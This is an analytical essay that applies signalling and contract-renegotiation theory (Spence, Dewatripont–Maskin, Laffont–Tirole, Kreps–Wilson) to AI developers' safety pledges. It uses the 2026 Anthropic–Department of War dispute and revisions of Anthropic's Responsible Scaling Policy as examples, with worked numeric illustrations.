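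In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to include an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services. This was a menu too, but it rewarded developers for promising less. On 24 February Hegseth told Anthropic that unless it agreed within three days, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its contractors. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

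Anthropic refused publicly. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI announced a deal the same day to replace Anthropic in the department's classified systems. Anthropic had a defence agreement worth up to $200 million, and estimated that the full measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

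Anthropic knew most of the penalty when it refused, so the refusal is good evidence that it would give up money to keep these two restrictions. It is weaker evidence that the company is careful in general, since Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development in the same month. OpenAI's deal does not show that it is careless. OpenAI had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer" with the department, though Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reportedly called this "safety theater" in an internal memo. A careful developer might also believe that elected governments, not companies, should decide how to use military technology.

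Consumers reacted within a day. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) cites data from the app-tracking firm Sensor Tower showing that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% on 28 February from the day before. Tech Digest reported that downloads of Claude rose 37% on the Friday and 51% on the Saturday. *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Claude passed ChatGPT to become the top app in Apple's store. These figures cover only a few days and have no comparison group. Some people may have been rewarding Anthropic's restrictions, but others may have been angry with the president or curious about an app in the news.

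Business customers were more nervous. Over a hundred of them contacted Anthropic with doubts about being associated with it, according to evidence the company gave the court, and one partner switched to a rival's model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration. The restrictions were not new, so these customers were probably reacting to the government's penalty. A developer therefore can't estimate its total reward by adding up what each audience would give it separately, because one audience's punishment can frighten others away.

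There is less evidence about staff. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* shows that employees of OpenAI and Google filed, in their personal capacities, a brief supporting Anthropic. This doesn't show that engineers would accept lower pay to work for a careful developer. Even a count of moves between laboratories wouldn't settle that, because engineers also move for salaries, shares and interesting work.

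Some investors, including the Nathan Cummings Foundation and Investor Advocates for Social Justice, supported Anthropic in the same case. According to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a report in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, the company raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, the largest sum yet from a stock market listing, and its shares rose 17% on the first day. Investors in general evidently did not expect the exclusion to ruin Anthropic. The listing doesn't show whether they would pay anything for its caution, since they were also investing in its models and sales.

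Two courts have ruled differently on the government's measures. On 27 August, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the supply chain designation was unlawful under the statute before her. But Hegseth had also used a second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under that statute, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported. The vote was two to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the majority did not require a bad motive under the second statute, while the dissenting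 judge did.

ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The judges accepted that the company might be sincerely careful and still let the department exclude it. The models assume that an audience will treat a developer better once it recognises that the developer is careful. But the department may have recognised that Anthropic was careful and still preferred a supplier without Anthropic's restrictions.

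The ruling lets the department keep Claude out of its own work and the work contractors do for it, but does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

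If the ruling stands, other developers will have to allow for a similar penalty. Suppose customers, staff and investors still give 60 to a developer they think is careful, but one government takes away 50 from any developer that keeps its pledge. A pledge of strictness 3 would then bring a careful developer 10 and cost it 30. Neither type would sign, and outsiders could not tell a careful developer deterred by the penalty from a careless one that would not have signed anyway.

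## What happens when both sides can renegotiate?

People who sign a contract can usually change it later if they all agree. If an AI developer puts a safety pledge in a contract with a customer, they can later agree to remove it, and both may want to once the customer has made up its mind about the developer.

Suppose a developer signs the pledge of strictness 3 from the worked example in January, in a contract with one large customer. The customer pays 60 because it thinks only a careful developer would accept such terms. The work the pledge requires is due to start in March. Assume for now that its only use is to show that the developer is careful, which the customer already believes by February. A careful developer would save 30 by skipping the work, so it offers the customer a refund of 10 to release it from the pledge. The customer gains 10 and the developer gains 20.

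A careless developer can foresee this in January. Keeping the pledge would cost it 60, but getting out costs only 10, so it signs as well and keeps 50. Once the customer realises that every developer signs and then asks for release, it learns nothing from a signature and will pay only what the average developer is worth, as if nobody had made a pledge. A careful developer is then worse off than under a pledge that nobody could change, unless at least half of developers are careful.

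*Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1990) describes a similar problem in a classroom. A teacher announces a test for Tuesday so that her pupils will study on Monday. By Tuesday they have studied and everyone would rather cancel the test, but pupils who expect it to be cancelled won't study.

Economists call terms *renegotiation-proof* if the parties would never later agree to change them. The same terms can be renegotiation-proof under some beliefs and not under others. *Contract Negotiation and Screening with Persistent Information* (Strulovici, 2017) gives the example of a contract that is efficient for one type of agent and wasteful for another. The other party should propose a change only if it is fairly confident that it faces the type for which the contract is wasteful. Similarly, a customer might keep a safety clause while it still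 has doubts about a developer, then agree to drop the clause once those doubts are gone.

Requests for release will sometimes fail. *The Screening Cost of Liquidity* (2026) models a party that promises a payment depending on later results but has some chance of renegotiating it away. The higher that chance, the less the promised payment helps sort the people who might accept it, and the more the party relies on paying in advance. In the pledge example, if customers granted half of all requests and asked for no refund, a careless developer would expect to bear only half the cost, so the pledge would need a strictness of 6 to keep that developer out.

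### Safeguards that the customer wants to keep

Safety work is rarely as useless as the example assumed. A customer that expects a test to prevent accidents will not waive it for less than it is worth to them. Each unit of strictness costs a careful developer 10 and a careless one 20, so each would pay at most that much to be released from it. The table shows what happens when both sides can bargain over a pledge the developer has already signed.

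| Value of each unit of strictness to the customer | Careful developer | Careless developer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Buys its way out | Buys its way out |
| 5 | Buys its way out | Buys its way out |
| 15 | Keeps the pledge | Buys its way out |
| 25 | Keeps the pledge | Keeps the pledge |

If each unit of strictness is worth 25 to the customer, neither developer can afford to buy its way out, and a strictness of 3 separates them as before. If each unit is worth 15, only the careless developer will ask for release, and it will have to pay at least 45. It could still gain up to 15 by signing, so the pledge would need a strictness of 4 to be sure of keeping it out.

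If each unit is worth only 5, the careful developer also wants release, at a price between 5 and 10 per unit. The careless developer can ask for the same deal. Both types then pay the same price for release, so the single-crossing condition fails and extra strictness cannot separate them.

A pledge can also combine useful work with work that has no value to the customer. Suppose the first two units are worth 25 each to the customer and the third is worth nothing. The parties will waive only the third, so the public keeps the useful safeguards. But a careless developer can now sign and do the remaining work for 40, which is less than its reward of 60, so the customer can no longer tell who is careful.

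Whether a customer insists on a safeguard also depends on whom it protects. A hospital may insist on tests that reduce the risk to its own patients, but it has less reason to insist on precautions against a stolen model helping criminals elsewhere. Some customers, like the US Department of Defense in its dispute with Anthropic, would rather do without a particular safeguard.

### Spreading the cost over time

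Many safety terms bind for years, which gives the parties more chances to change them. Dewatripont and Maskin's main model covers two periods, which we can think of as years. A firm buys insurance against low profits. Soon after signing, it learns whether its profitability will be low or high in both years, but the insurer sees only how many workers it employs. The insurer wants to pay out when profitability is low, and has to stop a profitable firm from pretending to be in trouble.

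If the parties could commit never to renegotiate, the best contract would require a firm that claims low profitability to employ fewer people in both years than is efficient, say 80 instead of 100. A profitable firm would lose more by cutting its staff than an unprofitable one, so it would not falsely claim low profitability. The firm accepts this waste in advance because it makes better insurance possible.

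After the first year, however, the insurer has seen the firm employ 80 people and knows that it is in trouble. Keeping the number at 80 for another year would now be pure waste, so the two agree to raise it to 100 and share the gain. A profitable firm that foresees this can collect the payout by running short of staff for only one year, so it may lie. Similarly, if a developer had to meet half of its strictness of 3 each year and the customer waived the second half, a careless developer would spend only 30 to get its reward of 60.

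Dewatripont and Maskin describe two simple ways to make the insurance contract renegotiation-proof. The contract can require the firm to employ the same number of people in the first year whatever its profitability. The insurer then learns nothing about the firm's profitability, so the two parties have no reason to relax the staffing rule for the second year. Alternatively, the contract can set an efficient number for the second year from the start and use only first-year employment to distinguish more profitable firms from less profitable ones, which leaves nothing to renegotiate.

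A developer could also do all the costly work in the first year. In the worked example this would work just as well, since a strictness of 3 costs a careless developer 60 regardless of when the work is due. In practice, doing two years' work in one would probably cost more, and the developer couldn't test models it hadn't built yet.

As a compromise, some profitable firms can also pretend to be in trouble during the first year, which leaves the insurer unsure which kind of firm it faces. If it offers to relax the staffing rule in the second year, it must also pay the pretenders more to stop them from taking the relaxed terms. When there are enough pretenders, the insurer prefers to leave the contract alone. The pretence thus keeps the costly staffing rule in place, but the insurer takes longer to learn which firms are really in trouble. Dewatripont and Maskin conclude that renegotiation tends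 to slow down the revelation of information. The delay is most worthwhile when the second year matters a lot compared with the first.

Under fairly special assumptions, the firm can get better insurance if the insurer cannot see employment in the first year. The insurer then has no early information to act on, although the firm can do as it likes that year. More monitoring is therefore not always better. Monthly inspections give a customer more chances to catch a developer cheating, but also more chances to decide that it has enough information to renegotiate.

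The possibility of renegotiation also makes rigidity useful. If the firm cannot change its staffing between the two years, the parties have nothing to renegotiate, and if the two years are alike, the parties can achieve the same result as if they had committed. But rigidity is a drawback when conditions change or new information arrives. A 2024 contract that fixed the tests a developer must run could be badly out of date by 2026.

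In Dewatripont and Maskin's example of bank lending, expected leniency attracts the wrong applicants. Every project needs a dollar for each period it runs. Good projects return more than a dollar after one period, while bad ones return nothing until the end of the second, when they return between one and two dollars. A bad project that returns $1.50 loses 50 cents overall. But once the lender has spent the first dollar, spending another brings back $1.50, so it lends again. Entrepreneurs with bad projects apply because they expect this second loan.

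A lender without the money for a second loan would deter borrowers with bad projects. They could go to another bank, but it would know less about the project and would therefore be less likely to lend. Spreading credit over several lenders thus discourages bad projects, though it also discourages good ones that take a long time to pay off.

A government agency that has spent a year building its systems around one developer's model is in a similar position to the lender. If the developer misses a safety deadline, granting an extension may cost the agency less than starting again with another developer, and careless developers can count on that when they bid.

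The parties could instead promise to forfeit a large sum to an outsider if they renegotiate. But as Dewatripont and Maskin point out, the parties would then be tempted to bribe the outsider to waive the payment, so the scheme works only if the outsider cannot be bribed.

### Paying for reports or for finished work

A customer can also reduce the danger by choosing what to pay for. Poitevin (1995), in *Contract Renegotiation and Organizational Design*, compares two ways to run a firm in which only the production manager knows how good the technology is. In a centralised firm, the manager files a verifiable report, and the owner then orders a production level from a list they agreed in advance. After the report, both know fairly precisely what the contract will give them and can easily agree on something better.

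In a decentralised firm, the manager chooses how much to produce, and the contract sets the pay for each amount. The owner learns nothing until the work is finished and only the payment is left to settle. The two can't then agree to change the payment, because one would lose whatever the other gained.

A customer that pays developers for declaring themselves ready for strict tests before running them has the same problem as the centralised firm. It would do better to pay when the tests are finished.

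Even then, the customer may learn enough when the work is only half done. Several economists raised this objection to Spence's model in the 1980s. Suppose only able workers would stay in school for a whole year. Employers could then tell who is able after the first day, so it seems they should hire those students immediately at the higher wage. But if they did, everyone would enrol for a day to get that wage.

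Noldeke and Van Damme found that the objection is only partly right. If employers make offers at intervals, say once a month, the two types never separate completely. But as the intervals shrink towards zero, separation becomes complete, as long as education can last long enough. Employers in this model compete and can see each other's past offers. An able student can turn down any early offer that would leave an employer with a profit, because she expects to get her full value a moment later. Employers therefore gain nothing by approaching her early.

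This changes if the offers are private. In *Education Signalling with Preemptive Offers* (Swinkels, 1999), students cannot use one employer's private offer to get a better one from another. If education does not make them more productive, there is no wasteful education in equilibrium. If pledges work similarly, a secret waiver may do more damage than a public one, because other customers cannot respond to it.

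### Renegotiation without limit

Poitevin and Beaudry (1993), in *Signalling and Renegotiation in Contractual Relationships*, let the two sides renegotiate any number of times before anyone carries out the contract. The least wasteful separating outcome (strictness 3 in the pledge example) is then never an equilibrium, though some wasteful terms can still survive. Different types may also sign the same contract at first and separate in later rounds, and their final terms can depend on how common the audience thought each type was at the start.

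A wasteful term can survive even when both sides are free to drop it. In Poitevin and Beaudry's game, the informed side makes the offers. A developer that asks its customer for relief may make the customer suspect that it is careless, so it does the required work without asking. Gretschko and Wambach, in *Contract (Re-)Negotiation with Private and Common Values*, explain that this suspicion can preserve the term only if the informed side has to ask. If the customer offers a waiver unprompted, the offer reveals nothing about the developer. Beaudry and Poitevin (1995), in *Contract Renegotiation*, likewise found that the limits on what a contract can achieve depend on who proposes the change. In their framework, those limits come from late ("ex post") renegotiation, while earlier ("interim") renegotiation does no harm.

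Gretschko and Wambach study the case in which the uninformed side makes all the offers, with no limit on their number. The lack of a limit matters because a customer limited to ten offers could stay silent for nine rounds and propose its ideal terms in the tenth, when nobody could reopen them.

Their results depend on whether the two sides rank the types in the same way. In a *Spence-type* environment, the type that can supply something more easily also provides more value by supplying it. For example, able students find education easier and gain more productivity from it. The uninformed side can then replace any inefficient contract with a single new one that it and both types prefer, without first learning more about them. No inefficient contract lasts, and each type ends up with the terms that are efficient for it. The same is true if the value doesn't depend on the type.

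An audience can still learn something from the renegotiated outcome. When each unit of safety work is worth 15 to the customer, it is efficient for the careful developer to do the work and for the careless one not to, so they act differently. Strulovici calls this the "separating power of renegotiation". But if the work is worth nothing except as a signal, the efficient amount is zero for both, and the audience can't tell them apart.

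In a *Rothschild–Stiglitz* environment, the buyer values a good less when it comes from the type that can supply it more cheaply. Gretschko and Wambach give the example of a public authority that buys goods from a factory without knowing which technology it uses. The authority would rather buy from a clean factory because it pollutes less, but clean technology costs more to run. Inefficient contracts that only partly separate clean factories from dirty ones may then survive renegotiation, because moving to efficient contracts could leave the authority worse off.

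Safety inspections could fit either case. If careful developers fix the problems that inspectors find and careless ones ignore them, inspections are worth more at careful developers, as in the Spence-type case. If inspectors can force repairs and find most of the serious problems at careless developers, the situation is closer to the Rothschild–Stiglitz case. A government would need to know which case applies to predict what would remain of its inspection terms after renegotiation.

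Economists have not agreed on a definition of renegotiation-proofness for relationships with no end date. Under one definition, an arrangement is renegotiation-proof only if the parties would never jointly prefer another arrangement that passes the same test. Frug and Gavan (2026) show in *On the Impossibility of Stability-Based Equilibria in Infinite Horizon* that definitions of this kind can rule out every equilibrium. AI developers and governments usually deal with each other indefinitely, so results from two-period models may not apply directly to them.

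### The ratchet effect

A careful developer may have a reason to hide that it is careful if its customer writes a new contract every year. *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) models a regulator that needs a firm to carry out a project in each of two periods. The firm knows how efficient it is, and its efficiency does not change. The regulator sees the final cost, but not how much of it reflects efficiency rather than effort. The regulator can write contracts for only one period at a time and cannot promise to ignore what it learns. The firm can quit at any time.

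If an efficient firm reveals its efficiency in the first period, the regulator will pay it just enough to stay in the second. If the firm instead passes itself off as slightly less efficient, it loses almost nothing in the first period and keeps some profit in the second. The firm therefore holds back because good performance today leads to tougher terms tomorrow, which is known as the *ratchet effect*. Laffont and Tirole mention garment workers at Levi's who hid finished stock to avoid looking too productive.

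Laffont and Tirole prove that when a firm's efficiency can take any value within a range, no first-period contract separates all the types. If the range is narrow, the regulator's best contract leaves a large share of types acting alike. A regulator able to commit would offer the same contract in both periods and not use what it learned in the first.

The pledge example has only two types of developer, but it shows how few payments can separate them. Suppose a government values each unit of safety work at 25, whoever does it, and wants a strictness of 3 each year. If it learns in the first year that a developer is careful, it will offer only 30 in the second, which just covers the developer's costs. If it thinks the developer is careless, it will offer 60. A careful developer can therefore refuse the first contract, look careless and make a profit of 30 in the second year. It will accept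 the first contract only if that contract pays at least 60. But if it pays more than 60, a careless developer will accept too, take the money and quit, so only a payment of exactly 60 separates the two.

The government could widen the range of payments that separate the two by asking for more work in the first year. With a strictness of 4, any payment between 70 and 80 would separate them. Laffont and Tirole likewise find that separation may be possible with only a few types, but that it requires increasingly extreme first-period terms as the number of types grows.

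In Spence's model, workers always want to seem more able than they are, whereas a firm facing a ratchet may want to seem worse than it is. An AI developer could face both pressures. Recruits and customers may reward it for looking careful, while a regulator may treat whatever it does voluntarily this year as the minimum for next year. An official could promise not to do that, but as Laffont and Tirole note, one administration cannot bind the next. A careful developer might then promise less than it intends to do, and outsiders would underestimate how careful it is.

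### A contract that discourages new offers

Courts could prevent much of this by enforcing clauses that forbid renegotiation, but they generally refuse. The American judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote in 1919 that "those who make a contract, may unmake it." *Self-Revealing Renegotiation* (Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz, 2026) cites his ruling and proposes a contract that the parties are free to change but never want to.

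Their main model is about hidden effort. Suppose an agency pays a lab a bonus if a later audit finds few problems with its AI model. The bonus gives the lab a reason to test carefully, but the result also depends on luck, and the lab dislikes risk. After the testing and before the audit, both would prefer to switch to a fixed fee, because the lab would avoid the risk and the agency could pay a little less on average. A lab that expects this change has no reason to test carefully. In the standard version of the model, even the agency's best contract gets the lab to test carefully only some of the time.

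Attar and colleagues add a private coin toss. In a hypothetical example, the original contract is worth 100 to the lab, and the agency offers to replace it with a fixed fee worth 101. Before answering, the lab can secretly report the offer to an automated system, which tosses a coin and shows the result only to the lab. Heads cuts the value of the original contract to 60, and tails raises it to 140. The lab takes the 101 after heads and keeps the 140 after tails, which averages 120.5, so it gains by reporting the offer. The agency would then pay far more than under the original contract, so it never makes the offer.

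The agency must not see the report or the result of the coin toss while negotiating, because it could tailor its offer to them. A court needs to see them later to check that the agency paid the right amount. The system therefore discloses them only if the original contract takes effect. Attar and colleagues include computer code for a blockchain version, which uses a public coin toss and gives the lab a choice of three secret reports.

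They prove that this contract achieves the same result as a binding promise never to renegotiate, and that a similar one works for any number of rounds. The simple version fails if the agency can add a side deal to the original contract instead of replacing it. For example, the agency could offer extra money that the lab would lose if it used the coin toss. Attar and colleagues describe a modified contract that deals with this.

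A developer's willingness to bear costs is hidden information rather than hidden effort. Attar and colleagues see no particular reason why their approach should fail with hidden information, but they leave the question open. Their contract also depends on the lab's right to keep the original terms until it agrees to new ones, and they say it does not in general work where one party can withdraw without the other's consent. The approach might suit a procurement contract between a government and a developer, but most published safety frameworks have no counterparty whose consent the developer needs.

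## What happens when the developer alone can revise the pledge?

Most AI pledges are not contracts, so the developer can change them without anyone else's agreement. Anthropic describes its safety framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), as a "living document". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board then approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is part of the company's own governance. Anthropic promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect and to record what changed, but customers and governments have no vote.

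*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that when Anthropic revised the policy in May 2025, no outside body could demand a justification or impose consequences. California now requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change, according to *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026).

People disagree about whether a pledge is a commitment if the developer alone can revise it. Holden Karnofsky (2026), the Anthropic employee who led the February 2026 rewrite of its policy, defends the new version in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He writes that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. One critic objected, in a discussion of the post on the forum LessWrong, that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. The worked example suggests that the answer depends on how easily the developer can drop the pledge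 and what it loses by doing so.

A customer with a contract can refuse to give up safeguards it values, but a developer that can revise its pledge alone compares only its own savings with its own penalty. If a careless developer saves 60 by dropping a pledge of strictness 3 and faces a penalty of 10, it gains 50, even if the safeguards were worth 75 to its customer.

### Adding revision to the example

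This extension is an illustration, not a published model. Let *q* be the chance that the developer can drop its pledge before the pledge binds, and let *k* be the penalty for dropping it. Suppose *k* is 10. The careless developer drops the pledge whenever it can, and the careful one keeps it.

A careless developer that signs has a chance of 1 − *q* of having to do the work, which costs it 20*s*. Otherwise it pays *k*. It stays out if its expected cost is at least as large as the reward:

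(1 − *q*) × 20*s* + *qk* ≥ *V*

With *V* = 60 and *q* = 0.5, this becomes 10*s* + 5 ≥ 60, so the pledge needs a strictness of at least 5.5, compared with at least 3 without revision.

| Chance that the pledge can be dropped | Strictness needed to keep careless developers out | Careful developer's net gain at that strictness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 30 |
| 0.25 | 3.8 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 10.5 | −45 |

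The careful developer still won't sign a pledge stricter than 6. At that strictness, the careless developer's expected cost is 120 − 110*q*. This falls below 60 when *q* exceeds 6/11 (about 0.55), so above that threshold no pledge separates the two types.

If the developer can always drop the pledge, *q* is 1 and strictness disappears from the condition. Only a penalty of at least 60 will then deter careless developers from signing. The pledge still needs a strictness of at least 3, or careless developers would sign it and keep it. As written, most published safety frameworks are close to this case, although a board or a staff revolt might block a change in practice.

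The example makes the strong assumption that careful developers keep their word. Keeping a pledge of strictness 3 costs the careful developer 30, while dropping it costs only 10, so without some other reason to keep the pledge, the careful developer would drop it too. At *q* = 1, both types would then have the same cost of 10, and the pledge could not distinguish them.

Separation would still be possible at lower values of *q*. If *q* were 0.75 and both types dropped the pledge whenever they could, a strictness of 10.5 would cost the careful developer about 34 on average and the careless one 60. Only careful developers would sign, but they would skip the promised work three times out of four. Signing would therefore show that a developer is willing to pay for safety but not that it is willing to keep its promise, and an audience may need to know both.

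### When keeping the promise costs more than breaking it

When developers can always drop a pledge of strictness 3, the careful developer keeps it and loses 30, while the careless developer drops it and loses 10. The single-crossing condition requires the careless developer to lose more. A stricter pledge widens the gap, because the careful developer loses another 10 for each extra unit of strictness and the careless one loses nothing more.

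The reversal starts well before *q* reaches 1. An extra unit of strictness costs the careless developer 20 × (1 − *q*) on average, which is less than 10 once *q* is above 0.5. For a pledge of strictness 3, the careless developer has a lower total expected cost than the careful one once *q* is above 0.6.

Suppose that 40% of developers are careful and that every developer, careful or careless, signs. A signature is then worth 24, so a careless developer gains 14 by signing and a careful one loses 6. The careful developers stop signing, just as the sellers of the best cars leave first in Akerlof's car market. A signature then suggests that a developer is careless, so the careless developers have no reason to sign either. If 60% were careful, a signature would be worth 36 and everyone might keep signing, but careless developers would gain 26 and careful ones only 6.

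Stricter pledges are probably also more likely to be dropped. Anthropic (2026) says that it met its existing safeguard standard at reasonable cost, but that the stronger safeguards it had planned for more capable models might prove impossible without collective action. It kept its existing protections but loosened the later requirements, turning some of them into recommendations for the whole industry, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Karnofsky thinks that a company that makes a commitment only to look good will probably abandon it once it would clearly restrict what the company does.

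Suppose each unit of strictness raises *q* by 10 percentage points. A careless developer's expected cost then rises from 45 at a strictness of 3 to 55 at 5, but falls to 54 at 6. It never reaches 60, so careless developers will sign a pledge of any strictness.

A pledge may have little effect even if the developer never revises it. Under an if-then commitment, the developer usually decides whether its model has crossed the threshold, so it can escape a duty by concluding that the model has not. Karnofsky describes enormous pressure at Anthropic to conclude that its models lacked the capabilities that would have required a pause, though he thinks the company made no unreasonable calls. Anthropic also found that tests often could not settle whether a model had passed a threshold.

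### What does dropping a pledge cost?

The penalty *k* can be much larger than any fine because it includes any reward the developer has not yet collected. It is the penalty Fearon had in mind when he wrote about leaders who tie their hands. Suppose the audience gives the developer a reward of 10 for signing and another 50 once it has done the work. A developer that drops the pledge before then loses the 50 on top of the original penalty of 10. The total penalty of 60 is just enough to deter careless developers, even if they can always revise. If the audience gives the whole reward of 60 on the first day, the penalty is only 10.

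Customers can hold back payment until the work is finished, but other rewards are harder to delay. An engineer who joined a company because of its safety pledge can resign when the company drops it, but she can't take back the work she has already done. Blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), argues that Anthropic benefited from its employees' belief that the policy was binding. If that's right, the company had already received part of its reward before it revised the policy.

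Outsiders also have to notice the change. Zhu compared successive versions of AI developers' safety frameworks with what the developers published about the revisions. In the eight revisions for which developers published an account, they did not properly identify 64% of the material changes to commitments. They mentioned about half of these changes only in general terms and left out the rest. They did not properly identify 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment and 52% of those that strengthened one.

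Language models did much of the coding, and Zhu was the only person to check it against the texts, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The changes were not secret either, since anyone could compare the two versions. But few customers will do that. If a penalty of 60 has only a 50% chance of being imposed because outsiders may miss the change, it deters a careless developer no more than a certain penalty of 30. (Zhu draws no conclusion about motives, and notes that the people who write these accounts may simply be keen on the new features.)

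### Can reputation make developers keep their word?

A company that launches a new model every year can lose future trust by breaking a pledge. Suppose each launch comes with a pledge of strictness 1 and brings in 60 as long as the audience trusts the developer. Keeping the pledge costs a careless developer 20, so it nets 40 per launch. Breaking it once would save 20 but lose at least 40 at every later launch, so the developer does better to keep it.

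This argument can fail when we work backward from the last launch. At that launch, a careless developer has no future trust to protect, so it will break its pledge. An audience that knows the developer is careless will expect this and place no value on the last pledge. The developer then has no reason to keep its word at the second-last launch either, and so on back to the first. The economist Reinhard Selten reasoned the same way about a chain store that threatens price wars against new rivals.

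Kreps and Wilson (1982) show in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* that a little doubt about the store's motives can stop the unravelling. In their version of Selten's game, rivals decide one after another whether to enter the store's markets. A price war costs the store 1, giving in costs it nothing, and it gains more than 1 if the rival stays away. Suppose each rival gains 0.5 if the store gives in and loses 0.5 if it fights. If the rivals think there is a 10% chance that the store enjoys price wars, a store that doesn't would still fight early rivals to protect its reputation. The rivals expect this, so they stay away until only three are left. Even a 0.1% chance keeps them away while more than ten remain.

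For an AI developer, keeping an expensive promise is the equivalent of fighting a price war to build a reputation. A careless developer may keep its promises for years so that outsiders continue to think it might be careful. This is good for safety, but it makes a clean record less informative, since careful and careless developers would both have one.

Reputation is better at making careless developers keep easy pledges than at stopping them from signing hard ones. If every launch came with a pledge of strictness 3, a careless developer would gain nothing overall by keeping its word. Future trust on those terms would be worth nothing to it, so it might as well sign once, collect the reward and drop the pledge. To be deterred from signing, it would have to lose something else by breaking the pledge, such as customers who buy its other products because they trust the company.

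Reputation also depends on patience. Suppose the store gains 2 from each rival that stays away. In Kreps and Wilson's model, an ordinary store then gives in to the first rival if it values the next encounter less than a third as much as the present one. A developer running out of money or a chief executive who expects to leave soon might be just as impatient.

The model is stronger evidence that reputation can work than that it will. Kreps and Wilson suspected that a theorist could get almost any result from such a game by choosing which small uncertainty to build into it.

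Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, considers someone who must decide whether to trust a person with unknown motives. Only actions can show that the person is reliable. A record of useful service can support a long relationship without a binding contract, but the trusted person sometimes benefits from exploiting that record. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) note in their summary of the research since then that people typically build trust early and destroy it later by exploiting it.

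In AI, the strongest temptation to break a pledge may come late. Suppose a careless developer expects ten more launches that will net it 40 each, or 400 in all. It then builds a model that would cost 500 to safeguard as promised. Dropping the pledge would lose it the 400 plus the penalty of 10, which is still less than 500, so it drops the pledge. A careful developer would spend only 250 on the same safeguards, and its ten future launches are worth 500, so it keeps its word. The audience can then tell the two apart, but the careless developer may already have released the dangerous model.

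If the stakes were several times higher, the wish to be trusted in future would not be enough to make even the careful developer keep its pledge. For example, the first company to automate most AI research might expect such a large lead that it no longer needed outsiders' goodwill. Its record of keeping small promises would be weak evidence of what it would do then. Karnofsky does not believe that any leading AI company would pause or greatly slow its work on its own because of a policy like Anthropic's.

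### What should outsiders infer from a revision?

A revision alone is little evidence that a developer is careless, because careful developers also have good reasons to revise their pledges, and even to weaken them. A test can go out of date, or a safeguard may turn out to be less useful than another that the same staff could build. Karnofsky found good commitments harder to write than expected, and thinks rigid ones can make a careful company do the wrong thing. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, and some of the changes strengthened it.

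How much outsiders can learn from a given kind of change depends on how much more often careless developers make it than careful ones. Suppose 60% of signatories are careful, and within two years 30% of the careful ones and 90% of the careless ones weaken their pledges. The table shows how confident outsiders should then be that a developer is careful, and how that changes if careful developers revise more often.

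| Careful developers that weaken their pledge | Chance that a developer is careful if it weakens its pledge | Chance that it is careful if it doesn't | Reward lost by weakening the pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 33% | 91% | 35 |
| 60% | 50% | 86% | 21 |
| 90% | 60% | 60% | 0 |

The more often careful developers revise, the less a revision harms any developer's reputation, so careless developers can revise more easily too. In Kreps and Wilson's model, giving in once proves that the store is weak, and they suggest that reputation is powerful partly because it is fragile. If a developer's reputation survives every well-explained revision, the developer has less reason to keep its word.

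This also limits how well reputation can deter careless developers. Suppose the reputational penalty for revising were large enough to keep all of them from signing. Outsiders would then assume that any signatory who revised had a good reason, so revising would not harm a developer's reputation, and careless developers could safely sign and revise. A revision looks bad only if some signatories are careless, so keeping every careless developer out would require some other penalty.

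Karnofsky wants people to judge each change on its merits, without presuming that change is bad. Mowshowitz replies that a company should face consequences for breaking a promise, even when breaking it is right, because other people relied on it. Karnofsky's approach gives outsiders a more accurate view of the developer if they can tell good reasons from bad ones. Otherwise, it gives every developer an incentive to come up with a good-sounding reason.

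Mowshowitz's approach makes promises more credible, but it also makes signing more costly for careful developers. Suppose a careful developer signs at a strictness of 3 and has a 30% chance of needing to drop the pledge for a good reason. With a penalty of 60, its expected cost rises from 30 to 39. It would still sign for a reward of 60, but it might prefer to promise less.

A useful first check is how much the revision reduces the developer's burden. Replacing a test with an equally burdensome one gives a careless developer no relief. Dropping a promised three-month delay just before a valuable launch removes a large burden, so that change is more suspicious even if the explanation sounds reasonable.

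An early, open revision is also weaker evidence of carelessness than a late one. Suppose the reward arrives at 5 a month for a year and the pledge binds only at the end. A careless developer would rather wait until the last moment, because it could lose the remaining 50 if it gave up the pledge after two months. Mowshowitz criticized Anthropic's change but thought announcing it early was better than silently breaking the commitments later. Still, a careless developer might also revise early if it expected to be caught or had already collected most of its reward.

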